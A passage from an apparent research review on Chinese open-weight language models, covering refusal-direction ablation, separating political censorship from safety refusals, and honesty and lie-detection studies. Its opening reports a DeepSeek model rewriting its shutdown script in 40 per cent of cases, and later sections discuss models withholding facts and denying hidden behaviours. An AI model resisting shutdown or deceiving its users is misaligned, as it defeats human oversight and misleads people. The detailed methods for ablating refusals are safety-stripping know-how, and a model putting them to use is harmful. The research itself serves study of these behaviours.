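However, the tiers depend on what a model can do, not on how reliably it refuses. Concordia found that the August V4 Pro had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open-weight models in all the areas it tested. If DeepSeek agreed, that model would fall into L1 in every area, even though it rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of cases without guardrails. Whether the policy would delay such a release then depends on how strict the "applicable safety evaluations" are. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of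 fixed numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing its full analyses for the most capable models.

The policy could also change which models researchers can study. If DeepSeek offers its strongest models only as hosted services, the downloadable ones will be older or less capable, and findings about their safety training may not apply to the models most people use.

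## What a refusal direction measures in these models

Jailbreak studies count a model's refusals. Anyone who has the weights can also look for what produces those refusals inside the model, usually with a refusal direction. In a Chinese open-weight model, this direction may reflect safety training, political training or both, depending on the prompts used to compute it.

### Measuring a direction and removing it

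An activation *h* is a list of numbers, several thousand long in most of these models, so researchers treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The refusal direction *v* is the difference between the average activations on refused and answered prompts, *μ*_refused − *μ*_answered, scaled to length one. The dot product *h*·*v* measures how far an activation extends along this direction. Ablation subtracts that part and leaves everything else:

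*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

If *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0), then *h*·*v* = 3 and *h*′ = (0, 4).

Ablation matters because directions that separate two groups of prompts are easy to find. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-8B's activations for 48 prompts. It perfectly separated politically sensitive prompts from controls, but the same kind of classifier also separated food prompts from technology prompts, and even prompts with randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 points in 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can nearly always separate two groups, however they are labeled. If ablating a direction stops the model from refusing, that is much better evidence that the direction is involved in refusal.

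Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this method to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Six of the 13 models they tested were Chinese: the four Qwen chat models and two Yi models, with 6 billion and 34 billion parameters, from the Beijing company 01.AI. The other seven were Llama and Gemma models. Ablating a single direction reduced refusals of harmful requests in all 13, so the main finding doesn't depend on the Chinese models.

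Some of their narrower findings do vary by model family. They tested altered models on the standard requests in HarmBench, with and without the default system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message). The altered Qwen-7B complied with 79.2 per cent of harmful requests when given its system prompt and 74.8 per cent without it. The altered Llama-2-7B complied with 22.6 per cent and 79.9 per cent respectively. Testing only Qwen would not have shown how much the system prompt can matter. Their explanation of how one kind of jailbreak suppresses the direction is based on a single jailbreak and a single Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters.

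Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, without sorting them by whether the model refused. They acknowledge that it could represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that some jailbroken models still represented a request as harmful while complying with it. A harmfulness direction would probably miss most political refusals, because the questions are harmless.

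*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts its prompts by whether Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B refused them. This comes closer to measuring refusal itself, but with a Chinese model, the refused group can include political questions if the prompt set contains any.

### Mixing political and safety refusals

Suppose that safety refusals shift a model's activations along a direction *s*, and political refusals shift them by the same distance along a perpendicular direction *p*. If a share *q* of the refused prompts are political, the measured direction is

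*v* = [(1 − *q*)*s* + *qp*] / √[(1 − *q*)² + *q*²]

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. With 20 per cent political prompts, the cosine between *v* and *s* is 0.8 / √0.68 = 0.97, so *v* looks like an almost pure safety direction. Its cosine with *p* is 0.24. Ablating *v* removes a fraction of each component equal to the square of its cosine with *v*, so the political component shrinks by 0.24², or about 6 per cent.

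| Political share of refused prompts | Cosine with safety direction | Safety component left after ablation | Political component left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.97 | 6% | 94% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.24 | 94% | 6% |

Political contamination depends on the political share of refusals, which can be very different from the political share of prompts. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) tested Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, refused 6.6 per cent of harmful requests and 25 per cent of politically sensitive ones. If a researcher gave this model equal numbers of each, 79 per cent of the refused prompts would be political. Under the assumptions above, ablating the resulting "refusal direction" would leave the safety component almost untouched. Thin safety training therefore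 makes political contamination worse, because there are fewer safety refusals to outweigh the political ones.

Ablation can affect behaviour more than the table's activation figures suggest. With an even mix, it turns a purely political activation *p* into ½*p* − ½*s*. If refusal in later layers depends on the sum of the two components, that sum is now zero, and the political refusal disappears even though half of the political component remains. If later layers respond to each component separately, the model may still refuse.

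In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests to help with crimes, unanswerable questions and tasks the model can't perform. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6. They also computed one direction from prompts of all 11 kinds, then ablated each direction separately and counted how many previously refused prompts the model answered.

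| Model | Directions from one kind of refusal | Direction from all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

Geometry explains part of this. If all 11 directions had cosines of 0.5 with one another, ablating any one of them would remove 0.5² = 25 per cent of each of the others. Ablating their average would remove (1 + 10 × 0.5)/11, or about 55 per cent, of every one. The rest of the difference may come from how later layers combine what is left. (The exact rates deserve some caution, because the paper's text describes a much stronger effect of the safety direction on safety refusals than these figures suggest.)

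None of the 11 kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues studied was political censorship, so they don't show where its direction would lie relative to the others. They found some internal features that many kinds of refusal share and others specific to one kind. If political refusals also use the shared features, the political and safety directions aren't perpendicular, and even a direction computed only from harmful requests would contain part of the political one.

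### Cosines between political and safety directions

Frank measured the overlap between the political and safety directions in five models. He computed the political direction from 24 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects and 24 controls on other subjects, and the safety direction from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

| Part of the network | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (7B distilled version) | Phi-4-mini | Yi-1.5-9B | GLM-4-9B |
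|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.14 | 0.93 |
| Middle layers | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Late layers | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

Ablating the safety direction would remove less than half a per cent of the political direction at a cosine of 0.06, and 86 per cent at 0.93. But when Frank recomputed GLM's political direction from 24 broader prompts, the early cosine dropped to 0.16, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.30. The model and the safety prompts hadn't changed, so the 0.93 can't be a general property of how GLM handles politics.

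An earlier version of the analysis used only eight safety pairs, and its results were badly misleading. It gave Yi a cosine of 0.83, which fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. For GLM's early layers, it gave −0.11, while the larger set gave 0.93. For Qwen3-8B, it gave values as high as 0.45, while the larger set never gave more than 0.06.

Frank attributes these errors to noise and recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs, but noise probably isn't the whole explanation. When he drew random groups of eight pairs from the larger set, Yi's cosine varied over an interval only 0.10 wide, far too narrow to explain an error of 0.77. The original eight pairs were probably unlike the rest. They covered only hacking, violence and social engineering, and their wording may have resembled that of the political prompts. A researcher who collected 90 pairs as unrepresentative as those eight could get a precise but wrong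 answer.

### Why a cosine near zero doesn't settle the question

Frank's political direction is the difference between sensitive prompts and controls, regardless of which ones the model refused. It may therefore mostly measure the subject of a question. Yi refused none of the political questions in English, so its political direction can hardly be a refusal direction, yet most of its cosines are similar to Qwen's. Phi-4-mini, an American model, also has almost the same cosines as Qwen.

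Political and safety refusals could share a good deal and still produce a cosine near zero. Suppose a sensitive question adds a component *t* for its topic, a harmful request adds a component *g* for its harmfulness, and every refusal of either kind adds the same component *r*. Let all three be perpendicular and equally long. If the model refuses every harmful request and a share *ρ* of the sensitive questions, the political direction points along *t* + *ρr* and the safety direction along *g* + *r*. Then

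cosine = *ρ* / √[2(1 + *ρ*²)]

If the two kinds of refusal shared half of their makeup and the model refused every sensitive question, the cosine would be 0.5. In a later test on 120 political prompts, Qwen3-8B refused 7.5 per cent. At that rate the cosine would be 0.05, about what Frank measured. On another set of 72 prompts the model refused 23.6 per cent, which would give 0.16, above Frank's 95 per cent interval for one of the middle layers (−0.07 to 0.11). His result is therefore evidence against a large shared component only if Qwen refused a fair number of the 24 prompts he used.

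A low cosine between two directions also doesn't guarantee that the behaviours are independent. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two directions in Qwen3-4B, one for declining ambiguous questions and one for declining questions beyond the model's knowledge. Their cosine was only 0.163, but subtracting the ambiguity direction still made the model decline fewer questions beyond its knowledge. The subtraction barely affected how often the model declined on safety grounds.

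The best way to test whether safety refusals and political refusals share a mechanism is to remove one kind and count how many of the other remain. Frank writes that ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B removes political censorship, despite the low cosine similarity between the safety and political directions, but he labels this an interpretation. His classification of 48 answers gives it little support, since 35 per cent were still refusals, another 23 per cent were evasive, and none was fully accurate.

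### Wrong events in Qwen3-8B

When Frank ablated the political direction in Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but confused historical events. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticise the Party. Of 96 answers, only 1 per cent were accurate, while 39 per cent described the wrong event, 20 per cent gave the wrong date, 14 per cent were entirely off topic and 19 per cent were garbled. Frank says that 72 per cent contained wrong events or dates, but his published figures for those two categories add up to 59 per cent. The larger figure seems to include the off-topic answers.

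This would be expected if the direction measures the subject of the question. Without the component that marks a prompt as being about Tiananmen, the model may still represent the prompt as being about a violent historical event and pick a famous one. Frank gives a similar explanation, that Qwen3-8B's knowledge of the events is entangled with its censorship of them.

The strength of the intervention could also be responsible. Frank multiplied the subtracted part by a factor *α*:

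*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*h*·*v*)*v*

With *α* = 1 this is ordinary ablation, which sets the component along *v* to zero. A larger factor multiplies the component by (1 − *α*), which reverses its sign and, above *α* = 2, makes it larger than it was. Every strength that Frank tried on Qwen3-8B reversed the component, and most also enlarged it. The model may have confused Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor because he pushed its activations far outside their normal range. The same strengths along the safety direction produced no wrong events, which favours Frank's explanation, but political prompts may have a smaller component along that direction, in which case the same strength would change the activations less.

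Frank had people classify answers from other models, including GLM, DeepSeek and Phi. None of the 32 answers given after political ablation described the wrong event. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 of 32, a change too small to support his conclusion that ablation removed censorship and restored factual answers in these models. GLM had often answered accurately without any intervention, so there was less censorship to remove.

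The choice of topics also matters within Qwen3-8B. A direction computed only from questions about Tiananmen eliminated nearly all refusals of those questions, but one computed from eight sensitive topics reduced refusals on a broad set of questions only from 23.6 to about 18.4 per cent. A model may have something closer to a separate direction for each subject than a single direction for all political refusals.

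### Removing political refusals and keeping safety refusals

García-Ferrero and colleagues grouped their prompts by how the model responded, which avoids the main weakness of Frank's political direction. They also changed the formula for the direction:

*v* ∝ (*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹(*μ*_refused − *μ*_answered)

Here *Σ* describes how activations vary among the answered prompts, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives less weight to differences that are common among ordinary prompts, such as whether a question is about code or cooking. In the best version, the researchers also weighted each prompt by how clearly the model refused or complied. They then pushed the activations away from refusal by a fixed amount instead of ablating the direction.

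In Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, refusals of sensitive political prompts fell from 92.35 to 23.82 per cent, while the model still refused 99 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. This shows that political and safety refusals can be largely separated in at least one model. The researchers didn't measure whether the new answers were accurate.

Safety refusals survived this well in only one of the eight versions they tried on that model. In the other seven, the model refused between 81 and 92 per cent of the harmful requests. The simplest version is the most informative, because it used the plain difference between sensitive Chinese political prompts and ordinary questions about China. This controlled for the country and included no deliberately harmful prompts. Removing political refusals with it still reduced safety refusals from 99 to 81 per cent. Political and safety refusals therefore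 seem likely to overlap somewhat, and the version that avoided the overlap needed more varied data and a better formula.

Even the best version may have lost some refusals the researchers would have wanted to keep. It refused only 24 per cent of the political prompts, below their target of 30 to 40 per cent. JailbreakBench wouldn't show this loss if it has few requests for content that could incite insurrection.

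The same method worked less well on two smaller, 4-billion-parameter models. Political refusals fell to about a third in both, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98 to 78 per cent in the model trained to reason and from 99 to 55 per cent in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all kinds of refusal in much the same way. Three models are too few to show that size is the reason. But many academic studies use models closer to 4 billion parameters than to 80 billion, so the results from the smaller models may be more relevant to them.

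A vector is a single direction no matter how many of its coordinates are large, just as northeast is one direction although it combines north and east. García-Ferrero and colleagues also argue that refusal isn't concentrated in a single direction, because the ten largest coordinates of their vector make up only 1.9 per cent of its total magnitude, but this doesn't follow.

Evidence from an edited copy of another Qwen model suggests more overlap between political and safety refusals. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a version that an outside developer had edited to remove its refusal direction. The original refused 23 of 27 questions about the events of 1989, and the edited version refused none. Developers usually compute the refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests. If this developer did so without political prompts, political and safety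 refusals in this model must largely depend on the same direction. Ko confirmed which parts of the model had changed but not how the developer calculated the new values, so the developer may have used political prompts too.

The edited model kept many official positions. When asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, it answered yes at least 77 per cent of the time in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The direction seems to control whether the model answers much more than it controls which side the model takes. Researchers who remove refusals from Qwen would be wrong to treat its answers as free of political training.

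DeepSeek's distilled models sometimes skip their reasoning on sensitive prompts, another form of restriction that a refusal direction can miss. Cyberey and Evans found that the 7-billion-parameter version did this on 75 per cent of such prompts but openly refused only 32 per cent. In about 44 per cent of cases it skipped the reasoning but still answered, often in line with the government's position. A label based on refusal phrases would put these cases in the answered group, which is one of the scoring errors that distort both averages.

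Cyberey and Evans therefore computed a separate "thought suppression" direction from the probability that the model would skip its reasoning. Pushing against this direction made the model reason again. When they pushed further on a question about Taiwan's independence, the model's answer changed from stating the one-China principle to acknowledging that the issue was complex, and finally to recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. The direction may affect the model's position as well as whether it reasons.

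### Circuits in Qwen, Phi and Gemma

A direction describes a pattern in the activations but doesn't identify which parts of the network produce it. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for those parts in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, concentrating on attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them.

He ran a sensitive prompt and a matched control, then swapped each selected head's activation between the two runs. A head is partly necessary for the difference in behavior if putting its control activation into the sensitive run makes the model behave more as it does on the control. It is partly sufficient if putting its sensitive activation into the control run makes the model behave more as it does on the sensitive prompt. In each model he found a "gate" head in a middle layer that passed both tests.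 When he switched it off, several later heads pushed less strongly towards refusal.

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Each percentage is a share of the difference between the sensitive and control runs in the likelihood the model assigned to the control prompt's answer. The effects are small, especially in Qwen, so no gate head controls refusal alone. In a human-scored test on harmful requests, Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 after Frank disabled its gate head, but only 8 of 33 after he disabled ten heads across several layers.

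This similarity makes it less likely that Chinese developers have built a special censorship mechanism unlike anything in American models. Political refusal in Qwen and refusal of harmful requests in Phi both seem to start with a few heads in the middle layers, which later heads reinforce. Researchers studying how refusals work in general therefore have some reason to use political ones, which pose less danger if the model begins to answer. But the experiment doesn't show whether the same heads in Qwen produce both kinds of refusal, which researchers would need to know to rule out a confound.

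The political prompts were also a poor sample of refusals. Qwen3-8B openly refused only 9 of the 120, and 8 of those were about Tiananmen. The Qwen results therefore mostly describe the model's activations on sensitive questions that it answered. If a researcher sorted these prompts into refused and answered groups and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's, the "political refusal direction" would largely be a Tiananmen direction.

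### When political training distorts the result

A study that computes its direction from clearly harmful requests and ordinary questions is the least likely to be distorted by political censorship, because no political refusals enter the average. Arditi and colleagues also got the same basic result in seven American models. If political and safety refusals are as separate as they appear in Qwen3-Next, political training should change such a direction very little. But Ko's comparison shows that researchers can't assume a model will keep refusing political requests after the direction is removed.

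A refusal direction is much more likely to mix political censorship with safety refusal if the researcher computes it from whatever a Chinese model refuses. Separating political from harmful prompts first, and reporting how many of each the model refused, would show how mixed the direction is. The researcher can then compute a direction for each group, remove each in turn and count both kinds of refusal. If removing each direction leaves the other kind of refusal unchanged, the confound is small for that model and those prompts.

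The political prompts need controls on the same subject. Comparing refused questions about Tiananmen with answered ones comes closer to isolating refusal than comparing them with questions about cooking or another country's history. Such controls are hard to find when a model refuses nearly every question about Tiananmen, but a request to translate a text about the protests could serve as one if the model fulfils it.

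Researchers also have to repeat the measurement for each model. Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B and found a cosine of 0.004 with GLM's own direction and almost no effect on refusals. Each model's coordinates are arbitrary, so the same concept could have unrelated directions in the two models. The test therefore can't show that the models represent the concept independently, which is what Frank concludes. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoided this problem in their comparison of Qwen and Llama by training a dictionary of features that covered both models.

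## Honesty research on models that withhold what they know

Removing a model's refusals doesn't make its answers true, as Ko found with the edited Qwen model. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines a system as honest when its statements match its beliefs, so a system that repeats an error it has learned is wrong but not dishonest. Researchers testing a method for making models honest therefore need false answers from a model that has learned the truth. Chinese open-weight models seem to produce many such answers.

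### Ignorance, refusal and falsehood

Suppose a user asks why the Chinese authorities detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008. The documented answer is that he helped to write and promote Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. A model might fail to give this answer for any of three reasons:

| Reason | What the model does | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know | Gives a wrong or vague answer because it never learned the fact | The fact stays missing in every format, and the wrong details change from run to run |
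| It refuses | Makes no factual claim about the subject | It declines the question but states the fact in another setting |
| It says what it represents as false | Asserts something that conflicts with a fact it has learned | It makes the false claim, and separate evidence shows that it represents the claim as false |

"Knowing" here means only that the model can produce or use the fact under some conditions. Researchers can't fully prove that a model doesn't know a fact, since a question they haven't tried might still bring it out. A refusal can also contain a falsehood. If a model asked about Liu Xiaobo replies "I have no information about this", the reply is false if the model can describe Charter 08, the manifesto he co-wrote, in another conversation. Replying "I can't discuss this" would avoid the falsehood because it makes no claim about Liu.

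*Telling FIBS* accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes the opposite of what it states. The truth may already be in the conversation, for example in a search result. The model may give the true answer once the researcher removes whatever pushed it towards the false one. Or the model may have done so well on its training text that it must have learned the fact.

Pressure to be dishonest is hard to remove when it comes from a political restriction. In many experiments, the pressure is an instruction to lie, which the researcher can delete. In Qwen, it comes from the weights, and the topic triggers it. To remove it, the researcher has to change the conversation format or modify the model, and either change could affect more than honesty.

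A correct answer in another format also doesn't show what the model represented when it gave the false one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that training can condition a model to make false statements that have little to do with its beliefs. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the contrary in the context where it makes the statement. By this standard, a model that calls the camps in Xinjiang vocational schools may be lying, or it may have learned to answer such questions with the official paragraph. R1's blank reasoning and template answers look more like a conditioned response than a lie.

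### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) builds a test of honesty methods from these models' answers. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and Covid. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with refusals at 50. The researchers selected the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting how many could come from each subject. They tuned their methods on 10 of these questions and tested them on the other 90.

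This scoring favoured questions that Qwen answered falsely over questions that it always refused. The researchers wanted this because they expected that removing refusals alone would solve most of a test made of refused questions. They also say they preferred questions with a mixture of true and false answers. But a question that Qwen answered correctly half the time and falsely half the time would average 50, the same as one it always refused. The lowest scores went to questions that it got wrong nearly every time.

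To find out what a good answer should contain, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times. They extracted the individual claims, merged duplicates, and dropped any claim that appeared fewer than three times. Gemini 3 Flash checked the claims for accuracy. The final list had over 1,500 facts, about 17 per question.

They then collected ten new answers to each question from Qwen3-32B and from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also accepts images. Gemini judged whether each answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact, and AI judges can make mistakes. The researchers counted a fact as recovered if more of the ten answers mentioned it than contradicted it.

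### Recovering the missing facts

Casademunt and colleagues tried several types of intervention, none of which used information about the censored subjects:

| Intervention | Facts recovered, Qwen3-32B | Facts recovered, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Truthful examples earlier in the conversation | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Plain text instead of the chat format | 85.1% | 60.9% |
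| Steering activations towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Further training on honesty | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The largest gain came from training the smaller model on honesty. In the training conversations, the assistant answered a question on an ordinary subject, honestly or not, and the user then asked whether the answer had been honest. The model learned to answer this second question truthfully. Qwen3-32B generated the training answers, so the model didn't learn the recovered facts from a Western model during this training.

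The share of facts that the smaller model never mentioned fell from 29.8 to 6.6 per cent, and the share that it mostly contradicted fell from 43.8 to 20.2 per cent. The gain came about equally from filling gaps and from correcting false claims. A typical answer still contained only 52.3 per cent of the facts, up from 14.1 per cent, and 37 per cent of the answers still contradicted at least one fact, down from 45 per cent.

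Removing the refusal direction from this model cut refusals from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent of answers, but the share of answers that contradicted a fact rose from 45.4 to 57.8 per cent. The model seems to have replaced many refusals with false answers.

The researchers also tried two methods that don't require access to the weights on larger models from three developers:

| Model | No intervention | Plain text | Truthful examples |
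|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

Neither method supplied the facts, so these large gains are hard to explain if the models didn't already know them. Length may account for part of the gains from the plain-text method, though, because it produced notably longer text than similar methods in the tests on the two smaller Qwen models.

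### Models that judge their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the two Qwen3 models could recognise their own untruthful answers. They classed an answer as truthful if it scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, gave more than half of the facts and contradicted none. They classed an answer as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and gave no more than half of the facts, so an evasive answer could count as untruthful without containing a false statement. They left out answers that met neither definition.

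They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of untruthful answers a detector flags and the share of truthful answers it passes. Random guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Detector | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, judging the answer as if another model wrote it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked to confess | 75.3% | 34.4% |
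| Probe (a small classifier that reads activations) | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B judged its own answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. The smaller model was 13 points behind, and its scores are less certain because it rarely gave truthful answers (probably only about 31, based on the published percentages).

The smaller model flagged 95.5 per cent of its untruthful answers when they seemed to come from another model, but only 20.5 per cent when the researchers asked it directly about its last response. It could clearly use information in the first setting that it didn't use in the second, which is evidence that it didn't simply lack the knowledge. However, it might have recognised the tone of official statements without knowing the missing facts.

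The probe is weaker evidence. Casademunt and colleagues trained it on ordinary statements paired with instructions to be accurate or inaccurate. They argue that its success on political answers shows that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. But the smaller model's probe did little better than guessing on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. It scored a false answer above a true one only 52.7 per cent of the time, so it may be reacting to something other than falsehood in the political answers.

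GPT-4.1-mini did best, even though it did not read Qwen's activations. A detector that knows the facts can evidently catch most of these answers from the text alone, which makes the task closer to fact-checking than to lie detection. Nobody can fact-check a model's denial of a hidden goal this way. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors based on activations or word probabilities on models trained to deny hidden behaviours. Median balanced accuracy was 50 to 65 per cent on these models, compared with 81 to 85 per cent on models that had only been instructed to lie. Casademunt and colleagues' suggestion that lie detection may be surprisingly easy is therefore best limited to claims that someone else can check.

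*Telling FIBS* used the same 90 questions to test Kimi K3 and five Qwen3.5 models. Its probes were trained on more than 150,000 examples covering many kinds of falsehood. In every model except the smallest, the probes scored a deceptive answer higher than a truthful one at least 98 per cent of the time. This is better evidence that political falsehoods share an internal signal with other falsehoods.

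However, the test used only the most clear-cut answers, leaving out 81 to 92 per cent of each model's output. The truthful answers came from only two questions for one model and at most 22 for any other, so a probe could have scored well partly by recognising the questions. The judge's labels also didn't depend on what the model believed.

### The case for a natural test

Honesty researchers usually study models that they have trained to keep a secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use specific knowledge without stating it. Because the researchers knew exactly what each secret was, they could easily measure success at eliciting it.

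But planted secrets may be unusually easy to find. Training on one narrow behaviour can leave traces in the activations that let a method succeed for the wrong reason. The model may also not believe what the researchers tried to teach it. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models and found limited evidence of real beliefs. One earlier model, trained to believe that its user was female, treated the user as male in 23 per cent of tests designed to reveal the belief indirectly.

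Chinese models avoid part of this problem. The experimenters didn't choose the falsehoods or train the model to state them, so a method can't succeed by exploiting a flaw in the experimenters' own training. The developers may have taught the official answers deliberately, but if so, they did it while building a commercial product. Many of the facts these models withhold are also well documented elsewhere, which isn't true of a model's hidden goals.

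The argument also requires that the model knows the truth. This is well supported for many of the facts, because the models stated them after interventions that couldn't have taught them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) adds evidence that post-training changed how Qwen2.5 handles these subjects. The study trained the base model to imitate the chat model's activations on harmless text. The imitation carried over to other subjects but failed on sensitive Chinese ones. It didn't fail on those subjects when the same procedure was applied to Llama 2.

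That result is consistent with suppression, but it doesn't show that the facts survived post-training. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Qwen3-8B described the wrong events after Frank altered its activations, so smaller models may not accurately know the facts they seem to withhold. Researchers need to check whether a model knows each fact individually.

### Objections to the test

Casademunt and colleagues kept about a tenth of their original questions, selecting those that Qwen3-32B answered badly. The results therefore can't show how often Qwen makes false statements about Chinese politics in general, but they can show whether an intervention helps, because the researchers collected new answers both with and without it. They used only the larger model's answers to select the smaller model's questions. Selecting them by the smaller model's own failures would have made its baseline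 look unusually bad.

More seriously, this selection also favours questions whose answers the model never learned. One test question asks when Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China and where he settled. A model could get the year wrong simply because it was never trained on it. The researchers point out that their methods recovered many of the facts, but this is little evidence that the models had learned the facts that no method recovered.

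The reference answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, a Western model, and another Western model checked them. Casademunt and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini because it answered accurately on these subjects and was about as capable as the Qwen models. Their other checks removed rare claims, but they wouldn't remove a slant that both Western models share. Such a slant hardly matters for a date or a criminal charge, but it matters more for a listed "fact" such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a violent incident at a Hong Kong metro station deepened public suspicion. GPT-4.1-mini's own scores are also inflated, because the test measures it against facts taken from its own answers.

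The test covers only Chinese politics, and some of its 12 subjects overlap, such as Tibet and the Dalai Lama, or Xinjiang and the Uyghurs. Casademunt and colleagues show that two methods also work on larger models, but this doesn't extend the result to more subjects. The result doesn't extend to every Chinese developer either. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, an online summary with the same title as the paper, reports that GLM, MiMo and Kimi models already scored high for honesty without any intervention.

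The strongest objection to the study comes from its own controls. Training the models on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, also made them more truthful, as did filling the conversation with random chat exchanges. The study's methods may have weakened the censorship only because almost any disturbance does, without making the models more honest in general.

Casademunt and colleagues largely accept this possibility. They write that some of the best methods seem to work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. They also suggest that ordinary instruction data may encourage honesty, though honesty data worked better than ordinary chat data in their comparison. They respond to the question of whether the censorship is simply weak by saying that even the most advanced models may be vulnerable to the same methods, which would make the methods useful for auditing.

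Another control suggests that whether further training removes censorship depends on the source of the answers. When the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but had DeepSeek-V3.2 write new answers, the benefit disappeared. Honesty scores fell according to the main text, but were close to the baseline according to an appendix. The original answers may have moved the model towards Western values, as the researchers suggest, or the DeepSeek answers may have been so similar to Qwen's own that training on them changed little. These comparisons used only the ten development questions, so they can't show which explanation is right.

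A better test would give the same trained model two sets of questions, one about Chinese politics and one about something unrelated, such as whether it had completed a task. If only the political answers improved, the training probably weakened a restriction. If both sets improved, that would be much better evidence of greater honesty. The table of recovered facts can't distinguish between these outcomes.

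### Honesty benchmarks with unnoticed political questions

Casademunt and colleagues chose political questions on purpose. A general honesty benchmark may contain a few by accident, and then the change in a model's score is

change in score = *w* × (change on political questions) + (1 − *w*) × (change on other questions)

where *w* is the political share. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions concern restricted subjects. A Qwen model answers 20 per cent of these truthfully and 90 per cent of the rest, for a total of 86.5 per cent. A new method raises the political figure to 80 per cent and changes nothing else. The total rises to 89.5 per cent, and the researcher reports a three-point gain in honesty. On a model without these restrictions the method might do nothing.

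Lie detectors are even easier to mislead. Suppose a researcher collects 100 false answers and 100 true ones from Qwen, and 80 of the false answers but only five of the true ones are about Chinese politics. A detector that flags every answer about Chinese politics would catch 80 of the false answers and pass 95 of the true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5 per cent. On a set without political questions, it would flag nothing and score 50 per cent. Including true and false answers to the same political questions would expose this shortcut.

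A benchmark can also mislabel ignorance as lying. If it labels 100 wrong political answers as lies, but the model didn't know the truth in 30 of those cases, a perfect lie detector will flag only the other 70. Its balanced accuracy will be 85 per cent, even if it never flags a true answer. A fact-checker that flags all 100 wrong answers and no true ones will score higher, although it can't tell a lie from a mistake. A researcher who chose between them by score would pick the wrong tool for detecting dishonesty.

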